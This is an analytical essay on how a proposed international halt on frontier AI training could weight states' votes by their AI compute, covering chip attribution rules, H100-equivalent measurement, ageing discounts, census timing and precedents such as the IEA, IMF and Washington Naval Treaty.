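# Whose Compute Is It? Attributing Private and Offshore AI Chips to States for Voting Weight

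## Votes weighted by compute and the question of whose compute it is

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. These chips, called AI chips or accelerators, include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Several proposals to limit advanced AI work through compute because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to find and count than research ideas. States would agree to halt training runs above a given size until they judged further development safe enough. One way to make that judgment is a vote in which each state's weight is proportional to the compute it holds.

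Weighting votes by compute requires an attribution rule, which determines the state or states each chip counts toward. Companies own most AI compute and keep some of it outside their home countries, so "the compute a state holds" is ambiguous. It could mean every chip on the state's territory or every chip its companies own anywhere in the world, and the two totals can differ greatly.

Neither the halt nor the compute-weighted vote exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what chips can and cannot enforce, places international compute proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The existing drafts mostly use methods other than compute weighting to determine who decides.

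### Decision rules in the published proposals

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10^22. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. New measures would need consensus between the two, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The Council could invite other parties to its deliberations, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of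 success in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They concede that the political will for the agreement is missing.

People have thought less about how a halt would end than about how it would begin. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would then have to agree to those conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In case the parties cannot all agree, Finke would let a designated subset of signatories decide for everyone, but does not specify how to choose the subset. A compute-weighted vote would be one way to choose it.

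Other designs assign decisions differently. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have an international agency set the limits on computation in discussion with the signatories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. A draft treaty for a global compute cap, circulating since 2023, provides for a yearly conference to review the cap and an agency that may lift it on compelling evidence of safety, but it gives no voting rule for either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns chips that enforce agreed rules themselves. Changing those rules would require either the consent of every major state or approval from *k* of *n* approvers, each with one vote.

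*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes votes weighted by financial stake. A group of democracies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would take 52 percent of the equity and the other founding members 15 percent between them, each investing in proportion. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries would vote. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone, while major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

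Forethought's design has no attribution problem, because the founders pay for their own equity and equity held by companies carries no vote for anybody. Denying votes to company holdings would not work for compute, because it would leave most of the world's chips uncounted.

### Why the question hardly arises at the World Bank

Existing bodies with weighted votes are in the same comfortable position. The World Bank weights a state's vote by its share of the bank's capital, and the International Monetary Fund weights it by the state's quota, the sum the state subscribes. A formula based on national economic statistics guides the size of the quotas. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, adds that ITER, the international fusion project, weights votes by contributions, and that Intelsat, the satellite organisation,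 weighted them by use of its system.

All of these organisations can take the weights from their own records. The World Bank does not have to work out whose capital it holds, because the governments that subscribed it are the ones that vote. Nobody subscribes compute to a treaty, and the chips were bought by companies for commercial reasons, often for use abroad. A compute-weighted vote would therefore give each state a weight based on assets that it mostly did not pay for and may be unable to control.

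### One chip and its claimants

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an Nvidia GPU sits in a cloud data centre in Brazil. Nvidia designed it in the United States, and TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's AI chips, produced it in Taiwan. An American cloud company owns it through a Brazilian subsidiary. A Singaporean firm operates the building, including its power and cooling, and a French AI developer rents the chip by the hour.

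Brazil is the host state, meaning that the data centre stands on its territory. Its police can enter the building and its regulators can cut the electricity. If that control is what matters, the right principle is a location rule, which counts a chip for the state where it stands. The United States can answer that the owner is an American company, subject to American orders wherever its machines are. A nationality rule counts the chip for the owner's home state, but this requires choosing which company counts as the owner. The legal owner is Brazilian, and only the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is American.

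The United States has a separate claim through Nvidia, because it licenses exports of the company's chips and can refuse the next shipment. A rule based on origin would credit either the state where a chip was designed or the state where it was made, and for most advanced chips these differ. Under a rule based on manufacture, the largest claimant would be Taiwan, whose status is disputed. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by their treaty without joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forethought's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to participate.

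Finally, the customer is a French developer. It chooses what the chip computes, which is what a halt on training restricts, so a use rule would count the chip for France. Singapore also has a claim because the operator's staff directly control the chip, but none of the four rules would count it for Singapore.

Often the chain is shorter, because a hyperscaler (one of the few companies with the largest data centre fleets, such as Google or Microsoft) may own the chip, run the building and train its own models there. The owner, operator and user then share one home state, and the only dispute is between that state and the one hosting the data centre. But foreign links turn up even where governments try to avoid them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks projects that governments promote as sovereign AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), which it published,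 lists Nvidia as the GPU supplier for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, with other foreign companies supplying servers and cloud platforms.

### Territory, provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) sorts several of these claims for a different purpose, to assess which countries have "compute sovereignty". It proposes three levels of assessment: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the accelerator vendors.

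Their evidence is a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these were Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Using the providers' customer websites, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres, and found AI accelerators in 132 of them. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries (32 in some accounts of the study), nine of which had only hardware suited to running models, not training them.

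ITPro reports the counts by territory, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* the counts by provider:

| | Regions with accelerators on its territory | Regions with accelerators run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies: Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| All other states | 57 | 0 |
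| Total | 132 | 132 |

The American share rises from 20 percent by territory to 66 percent by provider, and China's rises from 17 to 30 percent. The European Union, ahead of both by territory, drops to about 5 percent. The zero in the bottom row should be read with caution because the researchers picked providers only from the United States, China and Europe, so a Japanese or Indian cloud company could not have been counted.

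US companies clearly dominate the supply of AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic based on the Oxford data, puts their share above 95 percent, with China the only other country that has a domestic supplier. Voronoi applies this figure to all the world's accelerators, but the Oxford data is a census of cloud regions and can hardly support so broad a claim.

### From a description to a vote

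Hawkins and her co-authors could leave the three levels side by side. A country may be sovereign by territory and dependent by vendor, and they hold that the level that matters depends on the government's aims. A ballot has to end in a single number for each state. In general form:

*w(s)* = Σ [ *m(i)* × *a(i, s)* ] ÷ Σ *m(i)*

Here *w(s)* is the weight of state *s*, and both sums run over every AI chip *i* in the world on the census date, when the count that fixes the votes is taken. *m(i)* is the measured size of the chip, for instance in H100-equivalents, which express its peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. *a(i, s)* is the fraction of the chip attributed to state *s*, between 0 and 1. A state's weight is therefore the compute attributed to it divided by the world total. If the rule attributes every chip in full, the fractions for each chip add up to 1, and so do the weights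 of all states.

The choice of *a* can determine whether one state can lift the halt alone. Suppose state X hosts 60 percent of the world's compute and state Y hosts 40 percent, and companies from X own all of it. X has 60 percent of the votes under a location rule, 100 percent under a nationality rule, and 80 percent if each chip's voting weight is split equally between host and home states. If lifting the halt takes two thirds of the votes, X can do it alone under the nationality rule or the equal split, but needs Y under the location rule.

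Using the Oxford counts as votes would set *m* at 1 for every cloud region, whatever its size, which would seriously distort the weighting. OECD's *AI compute* explains that a region contains one or more availability zones, each of which may hold one or more data centres. A modest site and a giant campus can therefore count the same. The census also leaves out compute that never reaches the public cloud market, such as the chips a company keeps for its own models, and those chips matter a great deal to a halt on training.

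In the census paper, the highest degree of sovereignty requires data centres that are on the country's territory and belong to a domestic provider. As a voting rule, this would leave most of the compute without a vote, because at most 54 of the 132 regions could meet both conditions (26 for the United States, 22 for China and 6 for Europe). Negotiators would have to decide whether a two-thirds majority means two thirds of the world's compute or two thirds of the compute that has a vote. The same question arises if a state with many chips stays outside the treaty.

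### Four tests for an attribution rule

The formula accepts any set of fractions, so the criteria for choosing among rules must come from outside it. The first criterion is whether a rule tracks real control, because the case for weighting votes by compute is that a state's say should match its ability to resume or prevent large training runs. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that judging sovereignty by data location can overstate actual control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains. Judging by ownership can overstate the control held by the owner's home state. American and Chinese law can oblige companies to hand over data stored abroad, but that authority is much weaker than the power to keep a foreign data centre running against the will of its host.

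A rule must also rest on facts that rival governments can check. Finke makes a similar point about ending a halt, arguing that even a well-defined condition is of little use without evidence that all signatories trust. Buildings and power lines are visible from outside, but chains of subsidiaries and cloud contracts must be traced largely through documents. Proposals for a compute registry, such as the one in CFG's *Enhancing global AI governance*, would require owners to report the location and capacity of their large clusters.

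Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition ends the halt, regardless of its intent, and expects that others may spend resources to keep the halt in place. If votes were tied to chips, both camps could try to game the vote by building data centres or changing their registered owners. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and a limit on training runs does not in itself stop construction. Changing a data centre's registered owner can take even less time.

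The parties must also be willing to sign. Forethought's overview finds that weighted voting makes it easier to bring in powerful states, but raises the risk that weak states are exploited and lowers compliance. In the decades after the Second World War, about a fifth of international organisations used it, chiefly development banks and commodity bodies, while security organisations tended towards unanimity. The International Seabed Authority refused to accept weighted votes and failed to persuade the United States to join. Forethought also suspects that states may tolerate weighting only where members pay substantial sums into the organisation. If so, states would be less likely to accept votes weighted by compute, since most of the money spent on compute is private.

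According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), more than 150 countries have no data centres of the relevant kind. Under a location rule they would start with a weight at or near zero, although the risks that justify a halt fall on them too. Basic votes could give them a floor. The World Bank's main lending arm and the IMF distribute around 5 percent of their votes this way, independent of capital or quota. Basic votes would make little difference to the states in the middle, whose weight depends on the attribution rule. On the Oxford counts, the European Union would have about four times as much weight by territory as by provider nationality. Brazil, which hosts the only public AI compute in South America, would have a small vote by territory and none by provider nationality.

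## Measuring a holding: chip performance, age and wear

Before assigning chips to states, negotiators would have to decide how to measure each one. They could count every chip as one, or go by its peak speed, power draw or purchase price. They would also have to decide whether a chip should count for less as it ages. These decisions can shift voting weight as much as the choice of attribution rule.

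The size of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, can be stated in computing performance, power capacity, capital cost or number of chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the site at roughly 700,000 H100e, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that it had 1 million chips by January 2026, all of them Trainium2, which Amazon designs for itself. Whether the site counts for more than a rival's depends on which of these four measures the treaty uses.

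### Chips, watts and dollars

The number of chips is the easiest figure to explain but the least informative. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it supplies to Google, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the combined computing power of these shipments doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100e, because the newer models are faster. Giving states one vote per chip would ignore that improvement and reward them for buying slow chips in bulk. Amazon's older Trainium1, for example, would count the same as a Trainium2 despite being about a quarter as fast.

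Power's one real advantage as a measure is that outsiders can estimate it from substations and cooling equipment without entering the building. But the treaty would have to specify where to measure it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, and notes that a whole data centre typically draws about twice the total for its chips, with the rest going to servers, networking and cooling. If the treaty counts the whole site's power, a state in a hot climate gets extra votes because its data centres need more cooling. Wherever it is measured, power also favours inefficient hardware, because if two chips do the same work, the one that draws more power counts for more.

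Price has a different defect, because a vote based on purchase value would favour whoever paid more for the same computing power. An estimate cited by You and colleagues puts each Trainium2 at about $4,000, against more than $20,000 for an Nvidia H100. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, so Amazon pays about $6,000 per H100e. The chips at New Carlisle would thus count for about $4 billion, while H100s of the same total speed would count for at least $14 billion. The gap arises largely because Amazon designs its chips in-house and does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. The price of a single model also varies with the buyer. For AMD's MI300X, You and colleagues give a range of $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft paying near the bottom of it.

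The remaining measure is speed. It is the only one of the four that describes what a chip can do, which is what a halt on training restricts.

### Converting speed into H100-equivalents

In symbols, a chip's size in H100e is:

*m(i)* = *p(i)* ÷ *p*(H100)

Here *p* is the number of dense 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second. "8-bit" means the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half the entries because they are zeros.

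Google's TPUv7 peaks at 4,614 trillion such operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the example of one million TPUv7s, which come to 2.3 million H100e.

The H100 is going out of use. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This does not affect voting weights, because *p*(H100) divides every term in the numerator and denominator of the weight formula and cancels out. Some analysts already use a newer unit, the B300-equivalent, based on a recent Nvidia chip. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites estimates of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for American production in 2026 and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei's. On these estimates, Huawei's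 output is about 1 to 2 percent of the American figure, and the ratio would be the same in H100e if both conversions used the same number format.

That proviso matters because some chips have no 8-bit mode, and Epoch AI counts those at their 16-bit speed. Most chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip without an 8-bit mode gets about half the weight of an otherwise similar chip with one. One alternative is total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. On this metric, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI holds that the choice between these metrics makes no difference in most cases, because speed usually falls in proportion as the number of bits rises. A state that owned many of the exceptions would still have reason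 to dispute the choice.

The paper speed may itself be uncertain, which is a more awkward problem. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, published 16-bit figures run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, with 8-bit speeds twice as high. The 400,000 or so units Huawei made in 2024 come to about 113,000 H100e on the low figure and about 162,000 on the high one. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, and You and colleagues assume that it is double the 16-bit speed. Researchers can work with such assumptions, but under a treaty somebody would have to test sample chips, using a benchmark that every party had accepted beforehand.

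### What peak speed leaves out

H100e doesn't account for memory, even though a chip can perform operations only as fast as its memory delivers the numbers. Nvidia's H20, designed to stay within American export limits, counts for about 0.15 H100e but reads from memory slightly faster than an H100. Memory is often the bottleneck for inference (running a finished model), so an H20 can be worth several times its score for that work. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and much more memory, but both count as one H100e.

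Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. By this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured by peak speed in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A state that began that year with 10 percent of the world's capacity on both measures and bought nothing would end it with 2.2 percent by inference capacity and 3.8 percent by peak speed.

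For a vote on a training halt, peak speed seems to me the wrong thing to abandon lightly.

The large calculations in training depend mainly on it. But the case is weaker than it used to be, because developers now train models partly by having them generate and correct their own practice answers, and generating answers is inference.

H100e gives 100,000 chips in one hall the same weight as 100,000 scattered over a hundred towns, even though networking affects what they can train. A thousand H100s working at 40 percent of peak speed would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks, so even a small site can exceed it. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would keep the same thousand chips busy for almost twenty years. A run of that size needs very many chips with fast links between them.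 Negotiators could count only clusters above a minimum size, but owners just below it would then have a reason to join two buildings with a cable.

### China by count and by speed

Counting chips rather than speed makes a large difference for China. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up there, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives a share of about 18 percent by number of chips. The 18 percent figure is less certain than the 10 percent figure because it comes only from this report, which wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

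If both figures are right, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. The United States decides which chips its companies may sell to China, so American export policy would help set China's weight if votes were based on speed. China could reasonably prefer a count of chips, and the United States could just as reasonably object that a count would give votes for computing power that does not exist.

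Both shares describe what each country has acquired since 2022, which is close to what it has running today but not the same.

### Delivered chips and running chips

Most public figures record deliveries. Epoch AI works mainly from the revenue of chip vendors, who book a sale when they hand the hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers must then be shipped to the data centre and installed, and installation can take weeks or months. The world's stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, so a uniform three-month lag between delivery and operation would leave about a fifth of all delivered compute not yet running. The states building fastest would have the largest idle fraction and would gain most from a count of deliveries.

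Political decisions can make the lag much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. At peak speed, the stored chips amount to about 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. The decision whether to count stored chips could therefore change China's holding by about 30 percent of its level at the end of 2025.

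One argument for counting boxed chips is that their owners could install them within months, and a halt would probably last for years. But boxed chips are easy to move and to count twice, and they cannot train anything without power, cooling and a network. Counting only installed chips also gives owners less reason to stockpile hardware to gain votes.

### Five rules for old chips

Once the parties have settled on a unit, they need a rule for how a chip's age affects its count. Suppose state A has 1,000,000 H100e installed four years ago, and state B has 500,000 H100e installed today. If lifting the halt requires a two-thirds majority, the ageing rule could determine whether the vote passes.

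| Rule | What A's chips count for today | A's share today | A's share in two years, if nobody adds chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1,000,000 | 67% | 67% |
| Cut-off at five years | 1,000,000 | 67% | 0% |
| Exponential decay with a two-year half-life | 250,000 | 33% | 33% |
| Extra discount for speed relative to the best chip (A's run at 40% of it, B's are the best) | 400,000 | 44% | 44% |
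| Test that the chip still runs (a tenth of A's have failed) | 900,000 | 64% | Depends on further failures |

With no discount, A has exactly two thirds of the votes and can lift the halt alone. Under a cut-off, A keeps that power for one more year and then loses it overnight, which gives it a strong motive to force a vote before then. After that, B holds all the votes. If the halt has stopped chip production, B's chips also expire and no state has any votes from the fifth year on, so a cut-off would be a strange choice for an agreement meant to last.

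Exponential decay avoids a sudden drop in weight. A chip's weight is its H100e multiplied by 0.5^(age / half-life). Once nobody adds chips, every holding shrinks by the same factor each year, so the shares stay constant. However, the shares depend heavily on the half-life chosen. A has 33 percent with a half-life of two years and would have 57 percent with a half-life of seven.

Dividing each chip's speed by that of the current best chip leaves every state's share the same as in the H100e count. The best chip replaces the H100 as the unit, and the unit cancels out when shares are calculated. To change the shares, the ratio has to multiply the H100e figure, as it does in the table. A chip's weight then rises with the square of its speed, and it is hard to see what ability of the state that would measure.

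While construction continues, chip age and wear don't matter much for the world total. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up only about 2 percent of it. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals for a similar reason. An ageing rule starts to matter when growth stops, as it would during a long halt that covered chip production.

### The double discount

Most age discounts count a chip's age twice, because its H100e score already reflects its older design. A Trainium1 is about a quarter as fast as a Trainium2 and scores roughly 0.17 H100e. That low score fully accounts for its old design. Applying a two-year half-life to a four-year-old Trainium1 would cut its score to about 0.04, as though the chip had lost three quarters of its speed since installation. But a working chip performs about as many operations per second as it did on its first day, and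 faster chips elsewhere have already reduced its owner's share by enlarging the world total.

So an age discount needs some other justification. Chips might fail, or cost too much to run, or lose the support of their manufacturer.

Failure is the best of these grounds, but it supports only a mild discount. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost each year, giving a half-life of a little over seven years. A two-year half-life would mean losing 29 percent a year. The 9 percent probably overstates permanent failure, because technicians can return many faulty chips to service. On the other hand, Meta's cluster was fairly new, so its figures are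 weak evidence of how chips behave in their sixth or seventh year. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is disputed, and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

The depreciation periods in company accounts could serve as a ready-made schedule. Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the period for their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. In January 2025 Amazon cut its period from six years to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta moved to five and a half the same month. If each chip lost weight evenly over its depreciation period, A in the example would have 29 percent of the votes on a five-year schedule and 40 percent on a six-year one. That is a large difference to base on an accounting estimate that companies revise for their own reasons. The estimate also reflects how long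 a server is worth owning when its owner can buy a better one, so using it would reintroduce the double discount.

Energy cost has the same weakness. An old chip uses more electricity per operation, so an owner who is short of power will replace it when a better one is available. During a halt on chip production there is no better chip to buy, so the old one stays in use. A government that badly wanted a training run would hardly be deterred by the electricity bill.

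Chips lose software support slowly. Nvidia launched its Volta chips in 2017 and did not drop them from its CUDA programming software until version 13, in August 2025. They still run on earlier versions. Discounting chips that have lost support would also let a manufacturer, or the government that regulates it, reduce other states' votes by ending support for their chips.

Testing whether each chip still runs avoids all these proxies. It removes dead chips from the count and leaves the others at their measured speed, but it requires inspection. If the parties would not accept that, a half-life of around seven years would be a defensible substitute, based on the evidence from Meta.

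### Dilution and the census date

Even without an ageing rule, a state that stops buying chips soon loses most of its weight. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth of the world's stock at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A holding that makes up 10 percent of the total and stays fixed then falls to 0.9 percent in two years:

10% ÷ 3.3² ≈ 0.9%

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. At the more recent growth rate for the whole stock, 2.6-fold a year, the 10 percent holding still falls to 1.5 percent in two years.

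Dilution would continue during a halt that limits only training runs, because companies would go on buying chips to run the models they already have. If the halt also stops chip production, the shares stay nearly fixed, apart from breakdowns and transfers.

A frozen census counts every holding once and keeps the result for as long as the agreement lasts, while a rolling census repeats the count, say every year. If a frozen census uses a past date, nobody can gain votes by adding chips, and a state knows its weight before it signs. But the count soon becomes outdated if production continues. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chips less than a year old make up 62 percent of the stock, and after two years a frozen census would cover only about 15 percent of the world's compute. Votes would then reflect an outdated distribution of power. Announcing a future date instead would set off a rush to install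 chips before it.

A rolling census stays current, but it also gives states an incentive to add chips to gain votes. To go from 10 to 20 percent of the votes, a state must add an eighth of the world's stock, assuming that nobody else adds anything. The stock passed 15 million H100e in January 2026, and at the recent rate of growth it would reach about 39 million a year later. An eighth of that is 4.9 million H100e, or about two and a half quarters of Google's TPU shipments at the mid-2026 pace. This would be enormously expensive, but it is within reach of the largest buyers, and they might want the chips anyway. The parties could weaken the incentive by giving new chips a vote only some years after installation, but the count would then be somewhat out of date, as a frozen count is.

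The two kinds of census differ much less if chip production stops, because a frozen count would then need correction only for chips that fail or change hands. For a halt that covers factories as well as training runs, a frozen count is the simpler choice and loses little accuracy.

### Tons and replacement in the Washington Naval Treaty

States have agreed before on a common unit for measuring rival fleets of dissimilar machines. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships, chiefly battleships and battlecruisers. The negotiators had to decide what to measure and how to treat age. They were setting ceilings rather than voting weights, and they had no attribution problem because the ships belonged to navies.

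They chose standard displacement, which was the weight, in tons of 2,240 pounds, of a ship fully manned and equipped for war, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water. Like H100e, this was a single figure for a machine with many qualities. It took no direct account of speed, armour or the quality of the guns, and the treaty dealt with some of these separately, such as by limiting gun calibre to 16 inches. Ships already complete kept the tonnage they had under their own country's system, so the existing fleets did not have to be reweighed. Only later ships had to follow the common definition. A compute treaty could similarly accept an agreed figure for existing chip models, such as the Ascend 910B, and require bench tests for new ones. A common definition did not guarantee honesty, however. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for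 cruisers by more than a thousand tons.

The treaty applied no discount for age, so an old battleship used up as much of the allowance as a new one of the same tonnage. Instead, a state could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and begin building the successor after seventeen, but the parties agreed to start no new capital ships for the first ten years, with a few listed exceptions. A state could immediately replace a ship lost by accident. The treaty also restricted the rebuilding of old ships so that nobody could turn an old hull into a new ship under the same entry in the tables. It allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines.

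The negotiators based the ceilings only partly on a count of existing ships. Britain at first kept about 580,000 tons of capital ships and the United States about 500,000, but both were to end at 525,000 once replacement was complete. Japan's final figure was 315,000 tons, and France and Italy had 175,000 each. The negotiators could depart from the count because they were bargaining over ceilings. A vote in strict proportion to compute would not allow such departures unless the parties wrote them into the weights.

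The replacement rule carries over to chips fairly well if holdings are measured by speed. A state with a frozen holding of 1,000,000 H100e could retire worn-out chips and install new ones up to the same total without gaining votes. If it could replace them chip for chip, its real capacity could multiply with each generation while the register showed no change. The age limit carries over badly because twenty years was a plausible working life for a battleship, while the world's compute, at the pace of the past year, grows almost sevenfold every two years. A rule for chips would work better if it allowed replacement only after proof that the old chip had failed or that its owner had destroyed it.

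## Counting chips where they stand

Once a chip's size is expressed in H100e, the simplest way to assign it to a state is by location. Under a location rule, the Nvidia GPU in the Brazilian data centre counts only for Brazil. In the weight formula, *a(i, s)* is 1 for the host state and 0 for every other state.

The case for the rule is that a host state can act without anyone else's consent. Brazil decides whether the building gets a permit and a grid connection. Later it can cut the power, close the site or seize the racks, and only it can admit international inspectors. If the parties to a halt found a forbidden training run there, the United States could pressure the American owner, but only Brazilian officials could lawfully enter the building and switch off the machines.

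### The territorial principle

Under international law, a state may make rules for its own nationals and companies wherever they are, but it may enforce them on another state's territory only with that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit on enforcement in the 1927 *Lotus* case. American police therefore cannot search a data centre in Brazil without Brazil's consent, even if an American company owns every machine inside.

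American worries about foreign data centres also start with the host state's jurisdiction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists this among the main risks, because local authorities may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts would also gain leverage that would be hard to undo, since relocation costs so much. Lawfare adds that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres overseas and fewer tools for securing them.

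The home state can still order the parent company to shut down its foreign machines remotely, and can punish the company if it refuses. But this works only if the company obeys, and the host state can forbid the company's local staff to comply.

### Votes by oil consumption and by GDP

International bodies that base votes on private economic activity have usually assigned that activity by territory. According to Forethought, commodity organisations weight votes by exports and imports. Customs records count a shipment of coffee as an export of the country it leaves, even if foreigners own the plantation. Merchant ships are an exception, since a ship is assigned to the state that registers it, wherever it sails.

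The closest precedent for compute is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 to share supplies in an emergency. Private companies handled much of the oil. Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the treaty text as amended in February 2022, gives each of 30 countries 3 general votes and divides another 100 by oil consumption. Some of the results:

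| | General votes | Oil consumption votes | Combined | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 42 | 45 | 24% |
| Japan | 3 | 14 | 17 | 9% |
| Germany | 3 | 7 | 10 | 5% |
| South Korea | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| Luxembourg | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| All 30 countries | 90 | 100 | 190 | 100% |

Ordinary decisions need 60 percent of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast. Ending group-wide emergency measures early, the treaty's closest equivalent to lifting a halt, needs 60 percent of the combined votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 countries must agree. The United States can't force such a decision. It can't block one alone either, because the other members hold 145 votes and only 114 are needed. Votes divided equally among members make up 47 percent of the total, compared with about 5 percent at the IMF and the World Bank.

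The treaty's emergency-sharing rules define final consumption as total domestic consumption of finished petroleum products, so fuel that a Japanese-owned factory burns in Spain is Spanish consumption. The voting article refers only to each country's share in total oil consumption and doesn't define consumption, but nothing in it suggests counting by ownership.

The voting weights are out of date. The Governing Board must review them every year but can change them only by unanimity, so any country that would lose votes can block the change. South Korea now uses more oil than Germany but still has one consumption vote to Germany's seven. Under the same amendment rule, the weights in a compute treaty would go out of date much faster. If the parties want a rolling census, each new count has to take effect automatically.

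GDP plays a similar part in the IMF's quotas. The IMF describes a formula that gives GDP a weight of 50 percent, openness 30 percent, economic variability 15 percent and international reserves 5 percent. With the compression factor that Forethought reports, it becomes:

calculated quota ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at rates that adjust for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of a member's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly narrows the gaps between members, so a member whose blended share is 20 times another's gets a calculated quota about 17 times as large.

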